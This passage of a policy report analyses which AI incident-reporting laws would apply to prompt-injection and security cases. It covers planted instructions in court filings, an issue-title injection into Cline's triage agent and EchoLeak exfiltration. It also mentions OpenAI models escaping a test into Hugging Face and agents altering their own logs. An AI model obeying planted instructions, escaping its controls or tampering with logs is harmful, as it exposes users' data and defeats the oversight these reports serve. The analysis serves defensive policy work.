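| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Large developers of such models, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

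### Article 73 and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider, normally the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, or in some cases from when the organisation using the system does. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

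Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Taking over an AI system is not in itself a serious incident, so Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 unless they lead to one of these harms.

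The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads the definition narrowly. It would require breaches of fundamental rights to be reported only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. It treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident, which could easily include obeying a planted instruction. But it limits causation to a system's intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and its examples of indirect causation are ordinary errors, such as a misread medical scan. After so many published attacks, a provider would have a weak case for arguing that nobody could have foreseen a particular hidden instruction.

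The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed only part of the AI Act. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They postpone the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026.

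However, the first postponed section contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 does not seem to bind any provider. The most sensible reading is that the duty formally exists but will have little practical effect before December 2027.

Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool in November 2027, never redesign it, and never have to report an incident involving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

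The delay also affects evidence, because the Act's logging rules are in the postponed sections and start 16 months after the reporting duty. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, the Act requires logs throughout a high-risk system's life, and companies must keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for an attack that plants false memories gradually. The hidden line in the Parauapebas petition may have been in the court's file for more than six months before anyone found it.

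### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns this into specific deadlines for companies that sign it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. The code is better suited to attacks than Article 73 because signatories must report a compromise itself.

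The first reports have concerned AI agents that attacked others. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case in which agents took over a wiki. Outside researchers found the problem before OpenAI or the AI Office did. A reporting deadline helps little in such a case, because the time limit starts only when the company learns what happened.

Another gap, according to the same article, is that Article 55 applies only after a company has put a model on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI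 and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One of these covers theft of a model's weights, but only if the theft leads to death or injury, so somebody could steal an entire model without triggering a report.

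The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Prompt injection is nearly the reverse, since an outsider deceives the model. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in clearly met this test. They argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control before anyone is hurt, because a government would learn little from a report of mass casualties.

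### Laws triggered by a compromise

Cybersecurity laws usually base the duty to report on the attack itself. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive on network security defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and requires important organisations to report significant incidents. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately requires organisations to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours.

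The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware sold in the EU, including products that were on sale before its reporting duty began. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report severe incidents, including any that has put, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's computer. Both duties apply even if nobody has suffered a loss.

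In the US, CIRCIA (the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act) will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report cyber incidents. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

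### Four cases

The table below applies these duties to four cases, assuming that each rule was fully in force at the time, the system was used in the rule's territory, and the final CIRCIA rule resembles the proposed one.

| Case | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | Cyber Resilience Act | CIRCIA | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian court filings | No: no listed harm | No: no harm or breach | No: the courts' tool is not a commercial product | No: no substantial incident | No: no listed harm |
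| Cline | No: not a high-risk system | Arguable: was the breach "serious"? | Very probably yes: malicious code in a release | Probably not: no substantial impact known | No: no listed harm |
| EchoLeak | No: no known harm | No: no known harm or breach | No: no known malicious use | No: a flaw, with no known incident | No: no known harm |
| Copying of Claude | No: not a high-risk system | Probably not: no theft of weights | Probably not: no product flaw exploited | Probably not: no listed effect on systems | No: no injury or catastrophe |

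The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the administration of justice, so a tool like Galileu could well qualify if it helped EU judges to research or apply the law. In the known Brazilian labour cases, staff caught the hidden text before it did any harm. Even a successful attack might not have met the Act's threshold for reporting. A slanted draft in one courier's appeal could violate the right to a fair hearing, but the draft guidance requires interference on a large scale.

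Cline is the only case in which one of these laws would very probably have required a report. Cline could argue that OpenClaw, the program the intruder added, was legitimate software, but users had not asked for it. This also depends on Cline having supplied its product as a business, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Cline would have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the release. It might also have had to report the theft of a working publishing token before then, because the thief could have used the token to distribute malicious code. But the duty depends on what a manufacturer knows. Khan's report in January showed a weakness but no evidence of malicious use, and the anonymous email in February contained only a claim.

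A report under the Act would also have been a more useful record than the GitHub advisory. A manufacturer's final report on an incident, due a month after the 72-hour notice, must include the threat or root cause that probably led to the incident. Cline would probably have had to discuss the issue title there.

EchoLeak created no duty to report because nobody has shown that it was used maliciously. The flaw's high severity score would not have changed that. If Microsoft had found an attacker exploiting it, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably have required a warning within 24 hours, assuming that Copilot counts as a product and not purely as an online service. The GDPR might also have required reports from the companies whose data leaked. There was no duty to report partly because such a theft is hard to detect.

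The copying of Claude doesn't fit these laws well, because Anthropic still had its model and could still use it. The closest match is the cybersecurity breach in the code of practice. Anthropic could argue that fraudulent accounts are not a breach, since the model answered them in the ordinary way. A regulator could reply that the laboratories evaded access controls on a huge scale. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is somewhat broader and expressly includes breaches of legal obligations that protect intellectual property. Even under that definition, the result would depend on whether anyone owns a model's answers.

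A harm-based trigger keeps the number of reports manageable. Hundreds of researchers and pranksters test AI systems, and a regulator who received a report of every planted instruction would soon stop reading them. The Cyber Resilience Act limits reports by requiring evidence of malicious exploitation or a severe incident. This is better for security than waiting for an injury, because other companies can still protect themselves if the first compromise is reported.

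### What a report about an AI agent should contain

Mandatory reporting is of limited use if reports contain only the fact that something went wrong. Arnold and Llerena write that existing state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

Pustozerova and colleagues, in a September 2026 paper drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, found no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. They argue for a separate scheme because an incident with a simple classifier may involve one input and one output, while an agent takes many steps. The harm may come from how those steps combine, even when each model and tool works as designed.

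They propose 17 fields, which the table groups and applies to Cline's triage agent.

| Fields | What they record | What they might have shown at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The full exchange and the text the model produced while reasoning | Whether Claude ran the command in issue 8904 |
| Data sources and memory | Where outside data came from, its version, and everything the agent read or wrote | The issue's title before its author changed it to "user error" |
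| Tools and operating system | Tools the agent could use, tools it did use, and its actions on the computer | Whether the agent's commands led to altered files in the build cache |
| Autonomy | The independence the design allowed and the independence the agent exercised | Whether anyone had to approve the command |
| Identity and delegation | Who started the task, whose permissions the agent used, and which parts of the system it trusted | A stranger's issue starting a job with Cline's permissions |
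| Several agents | Each agent's role and the messages between them | Probably little, since one agent did the sorting |

Several fields come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. Recording both is useful because one doesn't establish the other. For example, Cline's settings show that the triage agent could run shell commands, but not whether it ran the attacker's commands.

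The scheme would also help with EchoLeak. A record of the passages Copilot retrieved and its full answer could show that an outsider's email led to an image address containing private data. The scheme would do little to help with the copying of Claude, because the evidence lay in patterns across thousands of accounts.

The fields describe only the agent, so a report would still need basic facts about the attack, including its effect. It should also state how certain the reporter is of each step of the attack. If the form allowed only confirmed causes, companies would be tempted to leave out the prompt injection, as the GitHub advisory on Cline did.

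Two earlier proposals cover related subjects. In 2024 Bieringer and colleagues proposed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, but it covers AI systems in general and lacks the detail needed to describe incidents involving agents. In 2026 Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli proposed a minimum set of facts to record about a vulnerability in AI software. In Cline's case, such a record could have followed Khan's report in January, before any attack. The taxonomy would have been useful once somebody had stolen the token, and the fields for agents would have helped to explain how the theft happened. These proposals would work best with shared identifiers, so that a reader could trace the flaw to the incident and then to the agent's log.

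Pustozerova and colleagues also compare their scheme with a 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for agent incidents that involve no attacker. Their scheme adds reads and writes to memory, which can reveal tampering, and the chain of delegation, which can reveal where an intruder got in. They call the scheme preliminary, and they do not all endorse every part of it. Nobody has yet shown that companies can fill in all 17 fields at a reasonable cost.

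Formal standards are further behind. Pustozerova and colleagues cite ISO/IEC documents on controlling and overseeing AI systems, and several emerging protocols for communication between agents, but none of these is a standard for reporting attacks. CISA's new incident form, announced on 9 November 2026, includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, according to Mascellino. It uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attacks on which ATLAS is modelled, to describe attackers' behaviour. In the Cline case, the stolen token would probably be easier to describe in those terms than the issue title.

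### Secrets, privacy and manipulated reports

More detailed reports can expose more sensitive information. One proposed field covers the authentication tokens an agent used. A report that included a working token would give its readers the same access as the intruder, so reports should identify tokens without reproducing them. The agent's messages may also contain customers' documents, and its instructions may be trade secrets.

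Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who attacks a company that has a duty to report, hoping its report will reveal something confidential. Publishing only totals would help, but a competitor could still work out details of a real report by filing false ones and comparing the totals before and after.

They propose separating what a company records from what it discloses. The company could keep a full log for investigators and courts, and publish only broad categories. Each combination of categories has to fit several incidents, which will be difficult while there are so few. Anyone who follows the subject would recognise "AI coding assistant, altered npm release, February 2026" as Cline. A regulator that made the description vaguer might have to remove the detail that other companies most need.

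Privacy law creates a similar conflict, because the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, while a full record of an agent's work may include every email it read. Organisations could reduce the exposure by keeping the complete log for a limited time and extending that time only when something looks wrong, but they would lose evidence of slow attacks that nobody notices until after the log is deleted.

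A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that leaves the required fields looking normal. At Cline, an attacker running code on the triage agent's machine could have altered any log stored only there. Companies need to send logs promptly to a separate system where the agent cannot alter them.

A report about prompt injection may itself contain the attack. If a court's report quoted a hidden instruction and the regulator used a language model to summarise the report, the model might follow the instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could extract or plant information by exploiting agents that write or analyse reports. The regulator should treat quoted attack text as untrusted and give the model that reads it no access to other companies' reports.

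It is uncertain how much work this reporting would take. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory, and warn that too much paperwork could cause failures elsewhere. Filling in 17 fields during an attack would take engineers away from responding to it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. The EU rules already work roughly this way.

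The burden was also a theme of a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. Slides from the event, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate three activities that people often mix up. Companies share information continually to learn from one another, report to an authority after a specific event, and respond to that event by containing it. The slides warn against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

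The slides also warn that sharing information should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling competitors about a new jailbreak might create a legal obligation for a company, its lawyers would probably advise silence. The slides present the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members would have to file many of these reports and so have an interest in narrow rules. The concern is still reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by stating that sharing a warning does not by itself start a reporting deadline.

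### The aviation model

Companies may also hide incidents because they fear punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that a law can require reports and still protect the people who make them. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires reports of certain safety events and allows voluntary reports of others. Authorities must remove identifying details, and a principle called "just culture" protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

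Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, concerns about exposing commercial secrets have contributed to under-reporting. The two examples suggest that confidentiality rules matter at least as much as the wording of the reporting duty.

Parts of the aviation model would transfer well. An engineer who left the wrong token active, as someone at Cline did, should be able to say so without risking their job. According to act legal, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than aviation's, because a regulator or a customer's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

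Aviation's protections, however, are largely for individual workers, while the AI Act places its duty on companies, which may want to protect their share price as well as their staff. Full immunity would also be a mistake if it let a company ignore a warning for five weeks and then escape responsibility by filing a report. An exception for gross negligence, like aviation's, could address such a case.

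Another difference is that most aviation safety reports concern accidents and errors, so publishing them does not help attackers. Attackers on AI systems do read researchers' work, as the prompt in issue 8904 suggests, so authorities may need to warn the companies at risk before publishing the method. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit what officials may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal use of AI. Similar limits on incident reports would make those reports much less useful. For example, a report about Cline could have helped Datadog prepare for the attempt on its own triage agent, but only if the authority that received it had passed on how the attack worked.
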